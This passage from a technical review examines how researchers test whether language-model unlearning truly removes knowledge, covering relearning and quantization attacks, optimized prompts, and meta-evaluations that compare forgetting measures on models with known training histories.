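For facts that the model had learned in its general training, this recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method, provided that unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent. Most of the knowledge had survived, although the rate somewhat overstates how much, because guessing among four options already gives 25 percent. If the original model scored a hypothetical 80 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of 70.4 percent, and the retrained model would have regained 83 percent of the original's lead over guessing.

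These methods included RMU. Retraining also restored most of the accuracy that the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B had lost, which supports Arditi and Chughtai's finding that much of the knowledge remained in that model.

The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35 percent, so their accuracy after retraining was also below 35 percent. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining. With an error margin of up to 5.5 points, the test could not distinguish models unlearned with these two methods from one that had never learned the birthdays. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so a method that succeeds on TOFU may fail on knowledge from general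 training.

The test is sensitive to overlap between $T$ and $V$. In an earlier version of the birthday data, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different years, and retraining seemed to recover the forgotten information. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for two unlearning methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They trained a model on the birthdays with the upper half of its layers fixed, then unlearned them with the lower half fixed, so the weights that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining on $T$ brought it back to 83 percent. A failure to recover facts is less conclusive. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method that hid each fact in a different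 part of the network might pass the test, because retraining that uncovered some facts would leave the others hidden.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still uses the same split, retraining on 80 percent of the facts and reporting the rise in accuracy on the rest. Interpreting the rise requires knowing the accuracy before retraining, because a method that removed nothing would leave nothing to recover and also produce a small rise.

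### The form of the retraining text

Retraining a model on text about other subjects can restore facts it had unlearned. *BLUR* (2025) sorted texts by how relevant they were to the forgotten topic and found that more relevant texts restored more. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out that the collections of text differed in size, so one pass through each meant a different number of training steps. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of the more relevant texts disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the character.

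Yoon and colleagues then unlearned ten TOFU authors from a Llama 2 model and tested whether retraining could bring back their full names, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Retraining on other questions about the same authors brought back fewer names than retraining on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. This is surprising, because only the questions about the same authors contain the forgotten names. A model that had never learned such a name would be very unlikely to produce it exactly by chance, so the evidence is strong even without a control.

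Their explanation is that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answer ("The full name of the author is") and affected the name much less. Retraining with the same wording reversed that suppression. When they reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the method suppressed the wording and the names about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining no longer brought the names back.

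### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, classify forgetting by two questions. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance on the retain set collapses too, and reversible if brief retraining restores performance on the forget set. Unlearning should be irreversible without being catastrophic. They also look for signs in the hidden states and weights that could predict reversibility, using five diagnostics:

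- PCA similarity finds the direction along which a layer's hidden states vary most, in the original model and in the changed one, and takes the cosine between the two directions.
- PCA shift measures how far the average hidden state has moved along the original model's two main directions of variation.
- Mean PCA distance summarizes these shifts in one number. If the average state at layer $i$ has moved by $a_i$ and $b_i$ along the two directions, it is $\frac{1}{L}\sum_i \sqrt{a_i^2+b_i^2}$ over all $L$ layers.
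- CKA, which an earlier section used to compare retrained classifiers, measures whether the relations between hidden states for different texts have stayed the same.
- Fisher information, which CoFi also uses, measures how strongly the loss depends on each weight.

None of these metrics measures whether a particular fact is present. For example, adding the same vector to every hidden state can produce a large PCA shift while leaving CKA at exactly 1 and preserving every difference between the hidden states for different facts.

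In the main experiment, Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, unlearned paper abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. The table shows gradient ascent at three learning rates (the size of each training step). Accuracy is in percent and was 78.9 before unlearning. The retraining used the forget set.

| Learning rate | Accuracy, unlearned | Accuracy, retrained | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, retrained |
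|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.05 | 2.1 | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three cases, but the PCA distance indicated before any retraining which model would not recover. However, no single distance threshold separates the models that recover from those that do not. After gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of 40.4, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to recover from 33.9. Even within that Llama model, a larger distance did not always mean less recovery. Accuracy returned to only 43.6 percent from a distance of 1.3 with NPO, but to 77.2 percent from 2.6 with gradient ascent.

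Retraining on the forget set can also teach its contents, so it is unclear whether the model recovered old knowledge or learned the material again. In some runs, accuracy ended at 83.8 percent, above the original model's. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning had improved the model's representations, but an extra pass over the test material is a simpler explanation. They also took a model whose accuracy had fallen to zero and retrained it on other texts. When the amount of text matched the forget set, accuracy returned to 75.9 percent with retain-set text and 65.7 percent with unrelated text.

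Unrelated text cannot have taught the model those abstracts, but much of the recovery may have been the return of general language ability, since gradient ascent had also destroyed performance on the retain set. Accuracy on such material is presumably the share of tokens the model predicts correctly, and any competent language model can predict many tokens in an abstract it has never read. Comparing it with a retain-only model would show how much of the recovery was general ability, but the comparison here is with the original model.

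Xu, Yue and colleagues found that one method, which updates only selected weights, seemed to cause irreversible forgetting without being catastrophic. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 to 27.8 percent and rose only to 31.5 percent after training on unrelated text. Accuracy on the retain set also fell by 14 points. The retraining excluded the forget set, although 10 percent of that set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. "Irreversible" therefore means only that a particular amount and kind of training did not reverse the loss.

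### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. It uses no text about the forgotten facts, so it cannot teach them. In its simplest form, it rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.6 with 8. Suppose unlearning has changed a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both values become 25 and the change vanishes. With 8 bits, they become 29.7 and 32.8, and the change survives.

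Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The table shows the scores for verbatim memorization of the Harry Potter books. "KL" means that the retain term keeps the model's output probabilities close to the original's.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retain-only | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
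| GradDiff | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Rounding to 4 bits barely affected the retain-only control, so scores of 66 and 76 are clear evidence that the text was still in the weights. GradDiff's 17.9 is only slightly above the control. Averaged over the methods with a retain term, models kept 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. These averages should also be compared with the control rather than with zero, since the control scores about half as high as the original model on questions about the books.

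Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that unlearning with a retain term changes the weights only slightly, and that rounding then cancels these changes. A change smaller than half a step can still have an effect, contrary to their claim, because a weight just below a rounding boundary jumps a full step after even a tiny increase. With a step of 25 and a change of 1, about one weight in 25 would jump. Rounding therefore replaces many small, coordinated changes with a few large ones, which may be enough to destroy the effect of unlearning.

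A method can pass the 4-bit rounding test simply by changing the weights more. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a method that uses a high learning rate on selected parts of the network. When they added it to gradient ascent with KL, the score was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. In one of Xu, Yue and colleagues' collapsed models, accuracy stayed at zero after rounding to 4 bits, but retraining on the forget set restored it to 78.2 percent.

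### Information that the test supplies

To support their objection that tests can re-teach a model what it has forgotten, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of the questions, and its accuracy on the others rose substantially. They conclude that TOFU contains patterns that carry over from one person to another, so training on retained authors can supply answers about forgotten ones. This follows only if all ten questions about each author were on the same side of the split between training and test questions. Either way, a retain-only model would also gain from the training, so subtracting its score would correct for the effect.

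Feng and colleagues raise the same objection to optimized prompts, which are strings of tokens found by a search algorithm and placed before every question. One 100-token string raised an unlearned model's accuracy on about 1,300 WMDP biology questions to nearly 55 percent. They estimate that the string could carry about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers amount to about 1,430. Reaching 55 percent with four options takes only about 380 bits, so the string could have carried enough information, but that does not show that it did. The search used fewer than ten questions, so any other answers in the string must have come from the model itself.

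In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a string on that model using seven questions. Adding this string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have transferred memorized answers or helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had, since that model had not unlearned anything.

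They also object that the result depends on the task. After retraining, unlearned models regained their original accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when scored on the probabilities of the letters A to D, but fell short when scored on the probabilities of the answers' full text, especially after NPO. With an optimized string, accuracy was 53.9 percent when scored by letter and 26.3 percent when the model wrote its own answer. Retraining also tended to need fewer examples when their format matched the one used for unlearning.

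Feng and colleagues derive two principles from these results. "Minimal information injection" requires a test to add as little information as possible, and they propose that researchers state a budget for the added information. "Downstream task awareness" requires a test to cover the ways people will use the model, so researchers should report results for several answer formats.

### Designs that meet the two principles

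Retraining on the forget set violates the first principle, and its results are meaningful only when compared with those of a retain-only model. Retraining on the retain set teaches the model less of the forgotten knowledge, but if the knowledge doesn't return, that is also weaker evidence that it is gone. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge forgotten through its method did not return after retraining on the retain set. This does not show whether training on some of the forgotten facts would have revealed the rest.

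Quantization meets the first principle, and the experiments on MUSE partly meet the second by testing verbatim recall, question answering and membership inference. But quantization detects only knowledge hidden by small changes to the weights. Deeb and Roger's design can detect more, and it adds no knowledge of the tested facts if they are truly independent of the facts used for retraining. It falls short of the second principle because it tests only multiple-choice answers.

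On TOFU, researchers could meet both principles by retraining the unlearned model on some of the forgotten authors, testing it on the others in several formats, and giving retain-only models the same retraining. Song and colleagues already make this comparison by subtracting a retain-only model's gains. For knowledge from general training, no retain-only model exists, so the conclusion depends on how well researchers have separated the facts they train on from the facts they test.

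## Checking the measures on models with known training histories

The tests described so far often give conflicting results. Linear probes found little hazardous knowledge in models unlearned with RMU, for example, but brief retraining brought most of it back. Researchers can check which measures are reliable by applying them to models whose training data they know. A good measure should score high on models that have learned certain facts and low on models that have never seen them. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) takes this approach, trying its statistical test on retrained models before using it on unlearned ones. Dorna and colleagues turned the idea into a standard comparison for language models.

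### Two criteria and sixty models

Dorna and colleagues say a measure should be faithful and robust. A faithful measure distinguishes models that have the knowledge from models that never had it, and a robust one gives stable results when someone compresses or retrains an unlearned model.

To test faithfulness, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on different versions of TOFU and sorted the resulting models into two pools of 30. The models in the positive pool all learned the facts about the authors in the 10 percent forget set, from the original questions and answers, paraphrased answers, or Wikipedia-style biographies. In the negative pool, a third of the models trained only on the retain set. Another third also trained on the forget-set questions with wrong answers, and the rest on biographies of celebrities. They trained each version with five learning rates and two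 stopping points, for a total of 60 models.

The variants make it harder for a measure to pass this check for the wrong reason. A score that depended only on how familiar the questions were would also be high for models trained on wrong answers. A score that depended only on the exact wording of the stored answers would be low for models that learned the same facts from biographies.

Faithfulness is the AUROC for separating the pool of models that learned the facts from the pool that never saw them. ROUGE, which measures the word overlap between a model's reply and the stored answer, has a faithfulness of 0.79. In about one of every five pairs with one model from each pool, the model that had never seen the facts scored higher, probably because TOFU's answers repeat much of the question.

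To test robustness, Dorna and colleagues used about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods. They excluded models that had lost more than 20 percent of their general usefulness. For each measure, they also excluded models that it did not classify as unlearned at the cutoff that best separated the two pools. They then either rounded the remaining models' weights to 4 bits or retrained the models on the forget set for one pass.

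Let $m$ be a measure's value before the change and $m'$ its value afterwards, with higher values for more knowledge, and let $\Delta = m' - m$. The two robustness scores are

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\,1\right), \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\,1\right),$$

where "ret" stands for a retain-only model and "unl" for the unlearned one. (The printed formulas swap the labels for before and after. This version, which Lee, Kim and Jo give, fits the stated aim.) If rounding raises a measure from 0.2 to 0.4, $Q$ is 0.5, because the first verdict apparently missed some knowledge. If retraining raises the measure by 0.5 in the unlearned model and by 0.2 in the retain-only model, $R$ is 0.4.

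A measure's robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$, and its overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. These are the results for eight of the twelve measures.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
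| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength (how much of an answer a model can complete exactly) ranked first, and exact memorization (the share of tokens it predicts correctly given the true preceding text) ranked second. The truth ratio separated the pools best but was much less stable under relearning. Membership inference scores such as Min-K% also separated the pools well, but they changed a lot when the weights were rounded.

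Dorna and colleagues also tried reading answers from a middle layer through a newly trained output matrix. They left this test out because the resulting models performed so badly that eleven of the twelve measures had a robustness of 0.99 or 1.

Faithfulness depends only on how a measure orders models, so it gives no target value for unlearning, and even a validated measure can reward a model for forgetting too much. When Dorna and colleagues ranked unlearning methods, they combined four of the best measures into a forgetting score. GradDiff scored 0.97, while the retain-only model, which can still guess some answers, scored only 0.31. When general usefulness was the only other criterion, GradDiff ranked first with 0.87, while the same formula gives the retain-only model about 0.47. When the ranking also included privacy, which rewards similarity to the retain-only model, GradDiff ranked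 last with 0.009.

### Symmetric formulas

The formulas for $Q$ and $R$ penalize a measure only when it rises too much. Lee, Kim and Jo point out that rounding can also make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE whatever the model knows. The original formula counts such a fall as perfect stability. They replaced both formulas with versions that penalize changes in either direction. Both versions use the same score $s$ for how closely two numbers $a$ and $b$ agree:

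$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}, \qquad Q = s(m,\,m'), \qquad R = s(\Delta_{\text{ret}},\,\Delta_{\text{unl}}).$$

A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 now both give a $Q$ of 0.67. Falls used to score 1, so the new formula lowers their score. If the smaller value is a fraction $\rho$ of the larger one, a rise used to score $\rho$ and now scores $2\rho/(1+\rho)$, which is always at least as high. $R$ works the same way when both models change in the same direction, and is zero when they change in opposite directions.

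### Twenty measures compared

Lee, Kim and Jo applied these formulas to 20 measures. They used the same design for the two pools, and tested 150 unlearned models from eight methods. They added four membership inference scores scaled by a retain-only model's results, and four measures that use hidden states or weights. One of the latter four is their own Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which is computed by copying an unlearned model's hidden states into the original model. The table shows eight of the 20 measures.

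| Measure | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 | 0.875 |
| Min-K% | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.532 | 0.774 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 | 0.716 |
| Truth ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 | 0.456 |
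| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 | 0.051 |

UDS ranks first overall and in faithfulness. Extraction strength ranks third, although computing it requires only the unlearned model's output and the text the model should forget, not a retain-only model.

The truth ratio's relearning score of 0.234 lowers its overall score to 0.542. The truth ratio may have missed residual knowledge, or unlearning may have gone too far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retain-only model has a truth ratio of 0.4, an unlearned model has 0.1, and one pass of retraining brings both to 0.6. The unlearned model has changed more (0.5 against 0.2) only because it started lower, and $R$ falls to 0.57.

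The overall score can also be high for a useless measure. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that a measure with a constant value, which is perfectly robust but uninformative, would not score well. However, faithfulness is measured by AUROC, which is 0.5 for a constant. With a robustness of 1, the constant's overall score would be 0.67, higher than that of the truth ratio or ROUGE. Rescaling faithfulness so that guessing counts as zero would fix this and leave the top three in the same order. Without that change, the separate columns are more informative than the overall score.

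### Why internal access is not enough

Two of the four internal measures, UDS and the logit lens, lead the table, but CKA has the lowest faithfulness of all 20 measures and Fisher information the third lowest. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can change the geometry of hidden states, which CKA measures, without removing any knowledge. They argue that Fisher information reflects the course of training more than its content. Neither CKA nor Fisher information uses the right answer, whereas UDS and the logit lens both measure how well a hidden state predicts the phrase that contains the fact.

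A simpler explanation for CKA's relearning score of 0.013 may be that the original and retain-only models have very similar hidden states at some layers. The comparison places each model on a scale from the original model (intact) to the retain-only model (erased). If the CKA between these two is 0.99 at some layer, the whole scale covers a difference of only 0.01. A retain-only model that changed by that much in one pass of retraining would move from "erased" to "intact", even though its hidden states had hardly changed.

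The comparison also does not show how much of UDS's advantage comes from looking inside the model. UDS and the logit lens score only the phrase that states the fact, such as "historical fiction" for Carmen Montenegro, while the output measures score the whole answer. A fairer comparison would include the unlearned model's output probability for the same phrase, scaled by the retain-only model's probability. Lee, Kim and Jo did not include this measure, although it would take only one pass through each model.

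### How secure the first place is

Lee, Kim and Jo developed UDS, the measure that won. They also revised the robustness formulas and ran the comparison. The revision probably does not explain the win. It does not affect faithfulness, where UDS also came first. If retraining moves the unlearned and retain-only models in the same direction, the relation between $\rho$ and $2\rho/(1+\rho)$ implies that UDS would have scored at least 0.94 for quantization and 0.82 for relearning under the old formulas, or 0.92 overall. Other measures might have overtaken it, because the old formulas ignore falls, but UDS would have stayed near the top.

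The lead in faithfulness is less certain. The gap between UDS and the truth ratio is 0.024, while an AUROC of 0.95 with 30 models in each pool has a standard error of about 0.03, even if all 60 models are treated as independent. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because both measures were tested on the same models, but those models come from only six versions of the training data. The scores also vary between the two studies, although the pools have the same design. For example, exact memorization has a faithfulness of 0.90 in the first study and 0.817 in the second.

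The robustness scores differ even more. For Min-K%, stability under quantization rose from 0.48 to 0.923. The new formula can explain only part of this rise. If both studies average over models, a score of 0.48 under the old formula corresponds to at most 0.65 under the new one. The rest most likely comes from differences in the unlearned models. Dorna and colleagues quantized only models unlearned with a low learning rate, whose small weight changes are the easiest for rounding to undo. Lee, Kim and Jo describe no such restriction. The finding that membership inference is unstable under quantization therefore depends on how the models were unlearned.

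Within each study, different measures are also tested on different models, since each is tested only on the models it classifies as unlearned. The best cutoff for UDS was 0.77, and no model trained with IdkNLL to answer "I don't know" scored above 0.25, so the stability of UDS was never tested on those models. A measure that wrongly classified them as unlearned would have been tested on them. This approach is reasonable, because a measure should lose points for accepting a model whose knowledge soon returns. But it means that robustness reflects both which models a measure accepts and how stable it is.

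A more basic limit is that neither pool contains a model that encodes the facts without expressing them. The positive models learned the facts in ordinary training and the negative ones never saw them, so a measure of expressed knowledge can separate the pools well, as the truth ratio does. Only the robustness tests address suppression, and there researchers infer it from the knowledge that returns. A third pool of models that suppress the facts could fill this gap. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment shows one way to build it, because the weights that had learned the facts stayed fixed during unlearning. A measure of encoded knowledge should score these models close to the positive pool.

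The main comparison also covers only one model size, although Lee, Kim and Jo checked UDS separately on larger models. Eight of the 20 measures, including all four internal ones, need a retain-only model, which developers rarely have outside experiments like these.

### The test that energy would have to pass

Free energy was not among the 12 or the 20 measures. The existing pools would make a good first test because of the ten negative models trained on wrong answers. Ordinary training makes such a model confident in wrong answers, which also lowers its energy. Suppose that energy separated the other 20 negative models perfectly from the positive ones, but could only guess with these ten. Its faithfulness would be

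$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 10 \times 0.5}{30} = 0.83.$$

If all ten had lower energy than every positive model, it would be 0.67. The first word that contradicts what the models learned could raise the energy at later words, so energy might do better if the models read the true answer, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Energy would also need a fixed scale before anyone could compute its robustness to quantization. Suppose rounding raises a model's energy from −20 to −18. The symmetric formula gives 0.95. Lowering every logit by 15 beforehand would change no answer, but the energies would be −5 and −3, and the formula would give 0.75. One solution is to measure energy relative to the original and retain-only models,

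$$e = \frac{F - F_{\text{orig}}}{F_{\text{ret}} - F_{\text{orig}}},$$

which is 0 for the original model and 1 for the retain-only model. A shift that is the same in all the models then cancels, but a shift in only one of them does not, so researchers should report the mean logit as well.

Energy would be worth using only if it outperformed the highest token probability and entropy on the same models. The stress tests should also include models trained directly on energy, as in Energy-based Unlearning Alignment, because a measure that works on models trained for other goals can stop working once models are trained to optimize it.

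### Models that also take images

In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models that answer questions about images. They tested 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a benchmark of personal profiles with portraits. The pools had the same six kinds of training data as before.

The ranking was very different. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, came first with an overall score of 0.950, and ROUGE second with 0.921. ROUGE's relearning score was 0.964, compared with 0.203 in the study by Lee, Kim and Jo. The truth ratio scored 0.992 for relearning but only 0.814 for faithfulness. The most faithful measure, at 0.991, was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares a model's truth ratios with those of a retain-only model.

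Part of the difference comes from the formulas. Chen and colleagues penalize changes in only one direction, and they apply the quantization formula to a score for forgetting instead of one for knowledge. If rounding doubles the measured knowledge from 0.05 to 0.10, the forgetting score falls only from 0.95 to 0.90. Their formula then gives 0.95, while Dorna and colleagues' formula would give 0.5. A measure like BLEU, which is often low even for good answers, can therefore seem very stable. This does not explain the high relearning scores, because the relearning formula gives the same result in both directions.

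A bigger problem is that the labels of the two pools may not reflect what the models know. In the same paper's comparison of unlearning methods, the original model answered 38.8 percent of the forget set's multiple-choice questions correctly, and the retain-only model 36.7 percent. On a separate set of questions about the same people, the original model scored 27.4 percent and the retain-only model 40.4 percent. Training on the profiles had evidently taught the original model little that these questions could detect. If the same holds for the pools, their models hardly differed in knowledge, and the low faithfulness of multiple-choice accuracy (0.604) may be a fair result. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test may then have detected exposure to the profiles instead of knowledge of them.

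The opposite problem arises when a model can work out the answers without being trained on the forget set. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), a retrained model still answered 77 to 85 percent of the forget-set questions, because the retained data implied some of the answers. Unlearning moved 132 of 170 usable models closer to the retrained model in accuracy on the forget and retain sets, but moved 159 of them further from it in their activations. Measures based on answers and on activations would therefore have given different results for most of these models.

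### Facts from general training

*PULSE* (2025) notes that TOFU and MUSE test only knowledge that models gained through fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that these facts may be relatively isolated, so that undoing the fine-tuning removes them, while knowledge from general training is more entangled with everything else. Deeb and Roger's results support this distinction because two methods that seemed to remove fine-tuned birthdays left most knowledge from general training in place. A measure that works on TOFU could similarly miss knowledge that a model stores in a more distributed way.

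To test this, researchers need models whose general training they control. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built such models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model, using 100 or 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. The first version was trained only on that text. The second was also trained on book passages, invented biographies and test questions, each inserted a random number of times between 0 and 256. The first version can serve as a retain-only model for the inserted texts. For the second, the texts inserted zero times provide a further control, so researchers could test whether a measure rises with the number of copies.

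Whether a model appears to know a text depends on the measure. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset had a clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times into its training data than on passages it had not seen. A test of whether it could continue the passages word for word showed no difference until there were 16 copies. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt included most of the other details, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

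A model can also forget texts it was trained on. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model no longer showed any memory of them. If that model were placed in a positive pool, a measure that correctly found no knowledge in it would be scored as less faithful. Researchers who build pools from general training would therefore need to check that the positive models still have the knowledge, for example by asking for a biography's details with most of the text in the prompt.
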